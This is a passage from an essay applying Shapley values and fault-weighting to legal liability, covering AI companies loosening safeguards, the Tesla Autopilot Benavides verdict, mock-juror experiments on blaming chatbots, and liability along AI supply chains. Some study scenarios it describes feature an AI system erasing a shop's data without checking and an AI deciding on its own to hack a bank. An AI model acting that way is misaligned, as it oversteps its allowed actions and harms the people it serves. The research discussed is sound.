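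If ten companies in turn loosen their safeguards, each raising the overall risk by 5 per cent and considering that too little to matter, the risk ends up 63 per cent higher. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than its rival would limit this increase, because a company could not lower its safeguards to the rival's level. However, if every company had such a clause, the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

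Another problem arises when companies can still withdraw their models. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models through their own servers. Either could correctly say that withdrawing its model alone would change nothing, although withdrawing both would end the danger. If one company promised to restore strict safeguards once the other did, they would have a way to withdraw together, but OpenAI's announced conditions include no such promise.

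## The Tesla Autopilot verdict

Courts have to choose a rule for dividing responsibility, because someone has to pay a definite sum. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent responsible for a crash that killed one person and injured another. The car was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case* describes the August 2025 decision as the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident tied to Autopilot.

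### The crash on Card Sound Road

In 2019, Autopilot combined automatic lane-keeping with cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead. The driver still had to watch the road and be ready to brake or steer. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides agreed on.

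On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, while the automatic steering stayed on. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

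The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency braking by pressing the accelerator.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and that it was his job to notice stop signs. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off because the driver keeps ignoring warnings to pay attention. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot.

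According to Tesla's post-trial motion (Tesla, 2025), the victims' side argued that the design was defective because it let McGee use Autopilot on a road it was not meant for, checked his attention through his hands on the wheel without a camera to track his gaze, and braked automatically only for obstacles in the car's own lane. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla did not program the car to enforce this.

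They also argued that the warnings were inadequate. The manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had made ambitious public statements about what its cars could do. McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. After an investigation, the federal road-safety regulator found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name could lead them to trust it too much.

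Tesla answered that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had never read the manual or heard Musk's statements, and the company said no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented a collision like this one. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that cars designed to brake for objects outside the lane would also have braked for hazards that weren't there, risking rear-end collisions.

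### What the jury awarded

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's family and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33 per cent share came to $19.5 million and $23.1 million, or $42.57 million in all. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million.

The jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to McGee, who was not a defendant. He had already settled a separate claim, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains.

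In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

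### Two ways to reach 33 and 67

We can model the verdict as a coalition game between Tesla and the driver, McGee. McGee counts as absent from a coalition if he watches the road, and Tesla counts as absent if it sells the car without the alleged defects. Tesla could not have caused this crash with an attentive driver, since both sides agreed that McGee could have avoided or mitigated the collision by doing his part. So v({Tesla}) = 0 and v({Tesla, driver}) = 129, in millions of dollars. The value of v({driver}) is the harm that McGee's inattention would have caused in a car without the defects.

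Suppose first that this figure is also 0, so both parties were necessary. Each then has a counterfactual impact of 129, the whole loss, and the two impacts add up to 258. The Shapley value gives each party half the loss, or 64.5.

A weighted Shapley value can replace the 50/50 split with the jury's. The whole loss is the dividend of the pair {Tesla, driver}, and a weighted value divides it in proportion to the weights. With fault weights of 33 and 67, Tesla owes 42.57 and the driver 86.43. This result is not evidence for the rule, because weights of 10 and 90 would have reproduced a 10/90 verdict.

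The other way keeps the weights equal and changes the facts. Let p be the chance that the driver would have caused the same harm in a car without the defects, so that v({driver}) = 129p. If the driver joins first, he adds 129p, and if he joins second, he adds 129. His Shapley share of the loss is therefore

(1 + p) / 2

and Tesla's is (1 − p)/2. When p is 0.34, the driver's share is 0.67 and Tesla's is 0.33.

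Both calculations are reconstructions and neither is the jury's reasoning. The jury did not explain its percentages. They can also be combined, since with a fault weight of w for Tesla (as a fraction of the two parties' total fault) its share is (1 − p) × w. Many pairs of values give 33 per cent:

| Chance that the driver alone would have caused the harm | Tesla's fault weight | Driver's fault weight |
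|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 67 |
| 20% | 41 | 59 |
| 34% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 66 | 34 |

The last row describes a jury that thought Tesla was about twice as much at fault as the driver, but also thought he had an even chance of crashing anyway. The first row describes a jury that thought nearly the reverse about fault. We can't tell from the verdict alone which row is closer to what the jurors believed.

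The evidence gives little basis for estimating p. Alan Moore, an expert for the victims, conceded that McGee could still have dropped his phone and crashed if Autopilot had been unavailable. Another of their experts, Mary Cummings, said that any firm opinion on the point would be speculative. But p could be lower if the baseline is a car with a better Autopilot rather than a car without Autopilot. A camera that detected McGee looking down might have prevented a crash that would have happened in an ordinary car.

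Cummings also thought the changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from using Autopilot that day. If "probably" means more than half, p is below 0.5 and Tesla's share, at equal weights, is between 25 and 50 per cent. Tesla maintained that p equals 1, which would make its share zero whatever the weights.

Tesla's Shapley share falls steadily as p rises, but its legal liability drops suddenly to zero. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant's wrong more likely than not made the difference. At p = 0.34, the probability that the defects made the difference is 66 per cent, so the plaintiff wins. At p = 0.6, it is 40 per cent, so a court applying the ordinary standard would make Tesla pay nothing, even though its Shapley share would still be a fifth of the loss.

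### Injuries that follow one another

The rules for dividing a loss matter more when different parties caused different parts of it. Dehez and Ferey (2013) study cases in which one injury leads to another. In their sequential liability game, each wrongdoer adds damage that could occur only because all the earlier wrongdoers had acted. They call v(S) the potential damage of the group S.

Suppose a careless driver knocks down a cyclist, causing a loss of 40. The ambulance then crashes through its own driver's carelessness, which adds 30. A surgeon botches an operation that only the second crash made necessary, and this adds another 30. The potential damage is:

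- 40 for the car driver alone, or for the car driver and the surgeon
- 70 for the car driver and the ambulance driver
- 100 for all three
- 0 for any group without the car driver

The core, or set of acceptable judgments, requires each group to pay at least its potential damage. The car driver must therefore pay at least 40, and the two drivers together at least 70, so the surgeon pays at most 30. Payments of 40, 30 and 30 are in the core. Payments of 100, 0 and 0 are too, because none of the damage would have happened without the first collision. An equal split is not in the core, because the car driver would pay less than the damage from the first collision.

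The Shapley value is one division in this set. It divides each loss equally among those whose actions were needed for it. The first 40 falls on the car driver alone, the two drivers split the next 30, and all three people split the last 30. The car driver's share is therefore 40 + 15 + 10 = 65, the ambulance driver's is 15 + 10 = 25, and the surgeon's is 10.

The surgeon may deserve to pay more than that. If the surgeon was drunk, and a court considered this three times as bad as either driver's carelessness, the weights would be 1, 1 and 3. The last 30 would then split into 6, 6 and 18, for totals of 61, 21 and 18. The surgeon would still owe nothing towards the first two injuries, however serious the fault.

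This is why Dehez and Ferey argue that the weighted Shapley value matches the Third Restatement's two steps for dividing damages. The first step separates the damages into parts that cannot be divided further by causation, and the second divides each part by responsibility among the people who caused it. In the example, the parts are 40, 30 and 30. These are the game's dividends, and the responsibility shares are its weights.

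The match is convincing for sequences like this one. Later wrongdoers only add damage, so any set of weights gives a division in the core, and every division in the core corresponds to some set of weights, provided that a weight can be zero. Causation limits the divisions a court may order, and the court chooses among them according to fault.

It breaks down when causes are redundant. In the earlier theft example, each pair that included the developer had a dividend of 90, and all three parties together had a dividend of −90. No court divides an injury into parts that include a negative one. Fault weights also produce a perverse result in this example. If the user becomes four times as much at fault as each of the others, the user's payment falls from 15 to 72 − 60 = 12 and the deployer's rises from 15 to 45 − 15 = 30, because a heavier weight gives the user more of the negative dividend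 as well as more of the positive one.

In the Tesla case, the Restatement's first step, division by causation, can separate the death from Angulo's injuries but can't divide either loss further, because the same two parties caused both in the same collision. The 33 and 67 per cent shares therefore come entirely from the second step. The reconstruction with fault weights fits this procedure, but the one with a 34 per cent chance fits less well because it assigns the driver 43.86 million as damage he would have caused by himself. That figure is the whole loss multiplied by a probability, and it doesn't correspond to any identifiable part of anyone's injury.

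The core is wide in both reconstructions. If both parties were necessary for the harm, it allows any split. If the driver alone had a 34 per cent chance of causing the harm, Tesla can owe at most $85.14 million. The jury's split is in the core in both cases, but so is the one Tesla requested in case it did not win outright, with the driver's share "much closer to 100%".

### Whether one cause can be more of a cause

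Many lawyers would say that the jury's 33 per cent cannot measure factual causation, because a defect either was a cause of the crash or it wasn't. Richard Wright, whose NESS test appeared earlier, has long argued that a wrongdoer who helped cause an indivisible injury caused all of it, and that percentages only compare how badly the wrongdoers behaved. On this view, Tesla and McGee each caused 100 per cent of the harm, as the counterfactual figures also indicate, and the 33 and 67 per cent describe their relative responsibility.

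The Restatement is less strict than this suggests. Its factors for assigning responsibility include the nature of each person's risky conduct, including any awareness of the risk, and "the strength of the causal connection" between that conduct and the harm. A juror who thought McGee might well have crashed in any car could therefore reduce Tesla's percentage while still accepting that the defects were a cause. The chance p would then affect the second step, although the formula does not include it there.

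The philosopher Alex Kaiserman goes further in *Partial Liability* (2017), arguing that wrongdoers should be liable for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to it. He replies to the legal view that whether something was a cause and how much it contributed are separate questions, so a yes-or-no answer to the first does not rule out degrees in the second. Similarly, a person either is or isn't an owner of a house, but one owner can hold a third of it and another two thirds.

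Unlike shares in a house, though, causal contribution has no agreed measure. With p at 0.34, removing the driver's carelessness would have lowered the chance of the harm by 100 percentage points, and removing Tesla's defects would have lowered it by 66. Dividing responsibility in that proportion gives Tesla 66/166, or about 40 per cent, while the Shapley value gives it 33 per cent. The difference is almost $9 million, and neither calculation contains a mistake. Baron and colleagues raised this objection to degrees of causation in general.

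Kaiserman's principle also implies that if both parties were necessary causes and contributed equally, each should pay half, even if one was reckless and the other only slightly careless. Many jurors might reject this, because fault would affect whether someone is liable but not how much they owe. The two-step approach avoids this problem by using fault to divide responsibility when causation can't, and it needs no theory of causal degrees. It seems the better choice for a court that has to divide responsibility for a single crash between two necessary causes.

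### Who bears the loss if the driver cannot pay

The amount each party owes depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages. Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share. The judgment against Tesla followed this rule, so the company owes $42.57 million in compensation and the victims have no claim against it for the driver's $86.43 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect all $129 million from Tesla, which would then have to recover the driver's share from him.

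The two systems produce different results only if the driver cannot pay, which is likely for a private individual who owes $86 million. The table excludes McGee's settlement and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

| Driver can pay | Proportionate: Tesla's cost | Proportionate: victims receive | Joint and several: Tesla's final cost | Joint and several: victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.43 | 42.57 | 129 | 42.57 | 129 |
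| 10 | 42.57 | 52.57 | 119 | 129 |
| 0 | 42.57 | 42.57 | 129 | 129 |

Joint and several liability in effect combines two of the rules. Under counterfactual impact, the victims can sue either party for the whole amount, because both parties were necessary for the harm. The shares then determine what the wrongdoers owe one another. The impacts add up to 258 because they count the same harm twice, but this doesn't matter because the victims can collect only once.

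Wright defends the system on the ground that a defendant who caused the whole injury has no complaint about paying for it. Kaiserman's principle points the other way, because a party that contributed a third would owe only a third even if the victims went uncompensated. The victims in this case were bystanders to whom the jury assigned no fault, which strengthens the argument for making Tesla cover an insolvent driver's share. Against that, a manufacturer would become the insurer of last resort for every customer who drives recklessly, an outcome that the Chamber's brief says Florida law rejects. (Many states add thresholds to these rules. As Marquette University Law School points out, a driver who had sued Tesla over his own injuries and been found 67 per cent responsible would have recovered nothing in most of them.)

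### Why the punitive damages are not divided

The largest part of Tesla's bill, $200 million in punitive damages, falls outside all of these calculations. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total harm, which suits compensatory damages because they replace a loss. Punitive damages are not part of the harm that the coalition caused. They punish one defendant's conduct, and Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence to award them. Efficiency therefore does not apply to them, and the driver owes none of the $200 million.

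If the court had instead applied the percentages to the full $329 million in damages, Tesla would have owed about $109 million and the driver about $220 million. The driver would have paid most of the penalty for the way Tesla designed and sold its cars.

The percentages may still affect the punitive damages, because Florida caps these in most cases at three times the compensatory damages awarded to each claimant. The two sides disagree about which compensatory figure to use. Tesla triples its own share of $42.57 million, which gives a cap of $127.71 million and a total bill of about $170 million. The plaintiffs, relying on a pre-trial agreement between the two sides, argued that the cap should be based on all $129 million in compensatory damages, including the driver's share (Michigan Public, 2025). The cap would then be $387 million, and the $200 million punitive award would stand.

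Tesla supports its reading with the example of a defendant who is 1 per cent responsible for a $300,000 loss. That defendant owes $3,000 in compensation, but under the plaintiffs' reading could face $900,000 in punitive damages, 300 times as much. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages further, to no more than the $42.57 million.

The example is a fair objection to very large penalties for minor contributors, but Tesla's rule has the odd effect of making the maximum punishment for a design depend on how badly the customer behaved. If the jury had blamed McGee more and assigned Tesla only 10 per cent of the responsibility, the cap would have been $38.7 million for the same car, the same warnings and the same decisions by the company. Under that rule, each percentage point of responsibility adds $1.29 million in compensation and up to $3.87 million in punitive damages,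 until the cap reaches the jury's $200 million punitive award at about 52 per cent.

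## Mock jurors dividing fault for harm by a chatbot

The Miami jury could divide responsibility only between Tesla and the driver. A juror who thought Autopilot deserved some of the blame could not record this, because an AI system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to find out how much fault people would assign to an AI system if they could, and whom they would blame instead if they couldn't. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

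The 199 participants, all US residents, each judged two of four invented lawsuits. In each lawsuit they divided 100 per cent of the fault three times:

1. among the victim, the company that developed and deployed the AI system, the user and the AI system itself
2. among the victim, deployer and user, after learning that an AI system cannot legally be at fault
3. among the same three, after learning how the law turns their percentages into money

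Participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. An act counted as fault only if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

### The fake kidnapping

In one of the lawsuits, a fan of a TikTok influencer makes fake recordings of her crying that she has been kidnapped. He makes one with a chatbot called GenAIZ and the others with ordinary voice-cloning software, then shares them all on a fan forum. A scammer plays one to the influencer's husband, who sends $100,000 without calling her to check. The police never find the scammer or work out which recording he used. The family sues the fan and the chatbot's deployer, Z Inc.

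We can model this as a coalition game in which a party counts as absent if it takes due care. The loss happened only because the fan shared the recordings and the husband failed to call. Z Inc. is a null player, because the scammer could have used any of the other recordings, which all had the same words. The Shapley value therefore assigns $50,000 each to the fan and the family, and nothing to Z Inc. Nguyen and colleagues designed the case to suggest 80 per cent for the fan, who had broken the forum's rules, and 20 per cent for the family. Weighting the parties by fault can reproduce this split, as it did the Tesla jury's.

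These figures leave out the scammer, the only person who meant to steal. If he were counted as a third necessary party, the Shapley value would assign him a third of the loss. The verdict form had no line for him, so participants were already dividing his share among the listed parties before they were asked about the AI system.

Most participants respected the null-player axiom, which assigns no share to a party that contributed nothing. Nguyen and colleagues found that 93 of 106 divisions gave the deployer no fault in the fake kidnapping and a similar case about a diet plan. Participants followed the symmetry axiom, which assigns equal shares to parties that contributed equally, less closely. They had answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When two parties had identical answers, their shares were within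 ten points of each other in only 37 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent when each participant's shares were shuffled at random. The answers predicted the order of the shares much better. The party with more of these factors against it received at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent after shuffling.

This is weak evidence against symmetry, since two people who both had a duty may have neglected it to very different degrees. The experiment could not test efficiency because the form required the shares to add up to 100.

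### Where the AI system's share went

In the first round, 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of their two cases (the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 30 to 43). Participants assigned it fault in 16 per cent of the fake-kidnapping records and 37 per cent of the records for a case in which the chatbot deleted a shop's data. One participant, who saw no reason to blame the chatbot's maker separately, gave the chatbot 65 per cent of the fault for the deletion because it hadn't checked with anyone.

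Participants who thought of AI systems as having minds were not much more likely to do this. The fault they assigned to the AI system correlated at only about 0.1 with their ratings of how much the systems they use can plan or feel pain.

Companies have tried blaming AI systems as well. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, the airline called it a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But jurors may still blame the AI system even if defendants can't make that argument.

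To study that, Nguyen and colleagues compared the first two rounds. In one case, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the publisher cancels a $100,000 deal. Three participants began with the same division: 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI system. Once they could no longer blame the AI system, they gave the victim, deployer and user these shares:

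- 10, 55 and 35, which moves the AI system's whole share to the deployer
- 12, 47 and 41, which scales up everyone's share in proportion
- 25, 30 and 45, which lowers the deployer's share and raises the other two

Whether fault has "leaked" away from the deployer depends on what it should have inherited. Let a be the AI system's original share, and let D₁ and D₂ be the deployer's share before and after. The two measures are

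absolute leakage = a − (D₂ − D₁)

proportional leakage = 100 × D₁ / (100 − a) − D₂

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take all of the AI system's share, so the proportional division above leaks 8 points. Under the proportional measure, it leaks nothing apart from rounding. The last division leaks 25 points under the absolute measure and 17 under the proportional one.

Nguyen and colleagues ignored deviations of up to one point or a tenth of the AI system's share, whichever was larger. They found absolute leakage in 71 of the 97 records in which the AI system received blame (73 per cent). The leakage went only to the user in 31 of these records, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 records (27 per cent).

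The higher figure depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI system does. That view is reasonable, and Nguyen and colleagues compare it to an employer's liability for its employees, but someone who rejects it would see many of those 71 records as ordinary rescaling. The lower figure does not depend on that view, but it is based on few records. Some of these shifts may also be ordinary changes of mind, because no group repeated the first task with the AI system still on the form.

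The sample also differs from a real jury pool. Participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and a long record of completing online studies. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 did not finish it. The rest read one-paragraph summaries and decided alone, without lawyers or other jurors.

### Deleting a player

The Shapley value, a rule for dividing responsibility, doesn't determine who takes on a missing party's share unless that party contributed nothing. In that case, *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) explains that removing the party leaves everyone else's share unchanged under both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index.

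Deleting a party that did contribute can change how the others split the loss. The earlier theft of 90 required the developer's flaw and carelessness by either the deployer or the user, and the shares were 60 for the developer and 15 each for the others. Suppose the deployer is bankrupt and cannot pay its 15. Deleting it from the game means keeping only the coalitions without it, as though it had been careful. The loss would then have required both the developer and the user, so they would owe 45 each. Deleting the bankrupt deployer therefore triples the user's share and cuts the developer's by a quarter.

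Other ways of removing the deployer are just as easy to state:

| Treatment of the bankrupt deployer | Developer owes | User owes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it, as though it had been careful | 45 | 45 |
| Treat its carelessness as a background fact | 90 | 0 |
| Spread its 15 in proportion to the other shares | 72 | 18 |
| Split its 15 equally | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| Add its 15 to the developer's share | 75 | 15 |

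Each row covers the full 90, but deletion would not if the developer were the bankrupt party. The deployer and user could not have caused the theft without the flaw, so they would owe nothing and the victim would bear the whole loss. The same problem arises when an AI system was necessary for the harm. There would have been no loss if the chatbot had asked before erasing the shop's data, so deleting the chatbot from the game leaves nothing to divide, even though the data is gone.

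Game theorists use the term consistency for removing a player without changing what the others receive or owe. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025) describes the players who leave as receiving a payoff under some stated rule, and the smaller game is adjusted for that payoff. Applied to damages, consistency covers a deployer that pays its 15 before leaving, after which the developer and user still owe 60 and 15, but not a deployer that leaves without paying.

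American courts usually divide an insolvent wrongdoer's share among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 1983 California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which two solvent parties with 10 and 40 per cent of the fault ended up with 20 and 80 per cent. The court kept the facts and shortened the list of people who could pay, but it reasoned "as though the insolvent or absent person had originally not participated". Taken literally, that phrase describes deletion, which can give quite different figures.

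The participants faced the same situation in the second round, since the chatbot had still acted the same way. Spreading a missing party's share proportionally among the remaining parties makes sense when none of them has a special connection to it. A deployer has such a connection to its AI system because it built the system and profits from it. This is a better reason for assigning the system's share to the deployer than anything in the axioms.

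### Ratings that do not have to add up

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to rate each party separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings could add up to any total. Their British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks a bank after a conversation with a user. In one study, about 160 people each read one of three versions, and gave these average ratings for how far the user and the AI system caused the losses:

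| Version | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI system to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| The user asks for money and the AI system decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI system chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

The ratings changed sharply when the AI system chose the method, but hardly changed further when it also chose the aim. Counterfactual impact alone does not explain the ratings. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user 20 points higher than the AI system as a cause, although they thought the theft about as unlikely without the user as without the AI system.

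Another study tested something close to symmetry by swapping the roles. When an AI system ordered a person to hack the bank, the person scored 84 and the AI system 56, so the human received the higher rating both for giving the order and for carrying it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI system to refuse an order. If so, the two contributions were not the same, and the result doesn't show that people reject symmetry.

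Adding a negligent developer to the version where the AI system chose to hack lowered the user's rating from 51 to 38, although in the new version the user had also left the system unattended. The AI system's rating did not change significantly, and the developer's rating was 82. Describing the AI system as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, halved the user's rating to 25.

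The Shapley value also depends on what counts as one party, as in the earlier case of the merging groups. Counting a necessary AI system as two necessary components lowers the user's share from a half to a third. But the participants were not told to divide a fixed total, so their lower ratings for the user were not mathematically necessary.

These participants blamed AI systems far more readily than participants in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment did. This is probably in large part because Carro and Lagnado asked everyone to rate the AI system, did not teach a legal definition of fault, and in most versions mentioned no company that could take the blame.

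### When one percentage point decides the award

In the third round, Nguyen and colleagues told participants what their percentages would mean for a loss of $100,000. A third of the participants learned rules without thresholds, under which the victim's award falls in proportion to the victim's own fault and each defendant pays only its own share. The others learned one rule with a threshold, under which a single percentage point can make a large difference. The last two rows assume that the victim is not at fault.

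| Rule | Just before the threshold | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Victim 0% at fault: can collect $100,000 | Victim 1%: nothing |
| 50% bar | Victim 49%: can collect $51,000 | Victim 50%: nothing |
| Joint and several liability | Deployer 0%: owes nothing | Deployer 1%: may owe $100,000 |
| Joint liability from 51% | Deployer 50%: owes $50,000 | Deployer 51%: may owe $100,000 |

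As participants entered their percentages, an on-screen calculator showed the payments. Nguyen and colleagues expected some participants to adjust the percentages to help the victim.

Only 10 of 258 records crossed the threshold after participants learned the rule, nine of them in the victim's favor. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 records crossed a threshold that participants had not heard about. The estimated effect of learning the rule ranged from 0.6 percentage points for joint and several liability to 6.8 for the 51% rule. None of the four effects was statistically significant after the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study runs several tests. Across all four rules, the pooled effect was 3.9 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.6 that accounts for each person judging two cases.

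Participants who crossed the threshold rarely mentioned money. One raised the deployer's share from 10 per cent to exactly 51, now assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript was safe. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50 per cent to 49 and repeated their earlier explanation almost word for word.

Real juries seem more willing to adjust their findings of fault. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, analyzed 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005. In states that reduce awards in proportion to fault, juries assigned more than 50 per cent of the fault to 21.9 per cent of plaintiffs. In states where a plaintiff above 50 per cent gets nothing, they did so for only 7.5 per cent. Findings of 25 per cent or less were equally common in both groups of states, as one would expect if juries were lowering some plaintiffs'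 share of fault to keep them under the threshold. Some of the gap may instead arise because people who were mostly at fault have less reason to sue where they would collect nothing.

The experiment probably understates the effect. Its participants had already divided the fault twice and could see their previous answers when they learned the rule, so helping the victim meant visibly changing their minds. Most real juries in Best and Donohue's sample knew about the threshold before they settled on any percentages. Many participants' previous answers were also too far from a threshold for a small change to matter. For contributory negligence, Nguyen and colleagues considered a victim's share of 1 to 20 per cent suitable for the test, but only 23 per cent of the relevant records were in that range.

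### Joint liability for careless deployers and users

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI and so contributes to an unintended, indivisible harm. Their main reason is that users often cannot pay, so shifting fault from the AI system to the user may leave the victim with less. The table shows what the victim in the manuscript case would collect from the deployer under each of the three divisions described earlier if the user had no money.

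| Victim, deployer and user shares | Each pays only its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 55, 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12, 47, 41 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25, 30, 45 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Under joint liability, the split of fault between deployer and user does not affect how much the victim recovers, but any increase in the victim's own share still reduces it. Joint liability therefore would not help in the 23 records where fault shifted only to the victim.

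The proposal also depends on jurors not inventing fault to make a rich company pay. In the experiment, participants had assigned the deployer no fault in 58 records before they learned about joint liability, and only two of those changed afterwards, both to 10 per cent. Such a change could still cost a blameless company a lot. In one of the two records, the deployer went from owing nothing to possibly owing $90,000.

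The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would authorize joint and several liability across the AI value chain. Colorado's legislature debated such a provision for AI developers and deployers in 2025. The Sum & Substance's *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations* reports that the chairman of a technology trade group objected that developers cannot see how their customers use a system. The provision's sponsor replied that customers may not know everything about the system they are buying.

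Under Nguyen and colleagues' version, a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing, which partly addresses the trade group's objection. But a company found 1 per cent at fault could still owe almost the entire loss. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could slow innovation at smaller companies, but think stronger incentives for safety justify that risk. Ramakrishnan (2026) doubts that liability after the fact is enough, and argues that frontier AI also needs regulation in advance.

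The leakage results support joint liability less well than they support a narrower remedy, moving the AI system's share of the blame to the deployer. In the manuscript case, moving that 15 per cent would give the victim $55,000. Joint liability would add $35,000, which is for the user's own carelessness and has nothing to do with blame for the AI system. There may be good reasons to make the deployer cover that too, but they apply equally to harms that involve no AI.

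A court could apply the narrower remedy by letting jurors assign fault to the AI system and then adding that fault to the deployer's share. Courts already do this with employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, the jury found an employee 19 per cent at fault and the employer 45 per cent. The court added the two figures to get 64 per cent, which put the employer over the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint liability.

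## A chain of suppliers and the laws that divide liability along it

The court in *Spencer v. Johnson* gave the employee and the employer separate percentages and then added them. If it had treated them as one party, the Shapley value could have produced a different total. This matters more for AI products because several companies may work on one before anyone uses it.

In an invented case with five parties, a data supplier sells medical text that misplaces the decimal point in a maximum dose. A base-model developer trains a general model on the text without checking it. A fine-tuner, a company that trains an existing model further for a particular job, turns the model into an assistant for pharmacists but never tests the doses it gives. A deployer sells the assistant in an app that has no separate dose check. A pharmacist, the user, follows the assistant's answer without reading the label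 on the box, and a patient suffers an injury that costs $100,000. Ordinary care by any one of the five would have prevented the injury.

### Five parties or two

If a party counts as absent when it takes ordinary care, then v(S) is $100,000 when S contains all five parties and 0 otherwise. The five are symmetric, so the Shapley value assigns each $20,000.

Now suppose one company fills the first four roles. The game then has only two players, the company and the pharmacist. Neither could have caused the harm without the other, so each owes $50,000. The pharmacist's share rises from 1/5 to 1/2, and the total owed for the other four roles falls from $80,000 to $50,000, even though the mistakes and the injury are the same.

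When k of n necessary parties merge, their combined share falls from k/n to 1/(n − k + 1), as long as at least one party stays outside the merger. Parties therefore do better by merging if they expect to be held liable and by splitting up if they expect credit.

The pharmacist's Banzhaf index rises even more, from $6,250 to $50,000. The pharmacist's counterfactual impact stays at $100,000 and the degree of responsibility stays at 1, because both measures compare what happened with a world in which only the pharmacist acts differently. In that world the injury doesn't happen, however many companies made the assistant.

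Splitting a party can also raise everyone else's share, if the new parties could replace one another. In Sempere's example, an organisation has one vacancy that is worth 100 units once filled. With one qualified applicant, the organisation and the applicant get 50 each. With three equally good applicants, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.3. Similarly, if the pharmacist had consulted three companies' assistants, and any one of their wrong answers would have been enough to cause the overdose, the pharmacist would owe $75,000.

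### The Owen value

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It first divides the total among the groups, treating each group as one player, and then divides each group's share among its members. The calculation still averages over the orders in which the parties could join, but only those in which the members of each group join consecutively.

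Suppose the four suppliers form one group and the pharmacist another. The suppliers can arrive in 24 orders, and the pharmacist arrives either before or after all of them, which makes 48 orders. Whoever arrives last completes the harm. The pharmacist is last in 24 of the 48 orders and each supplier is last in six, so the pharmacist owes 1/2 and each supplier owes 1/8.

Once the groups are fixed, the pharmacist owes $50,000 whether the four suppliers are separate companies or a single company. But somebody has to draw the groups, and the table shows how much the result depends on how they are drawn.

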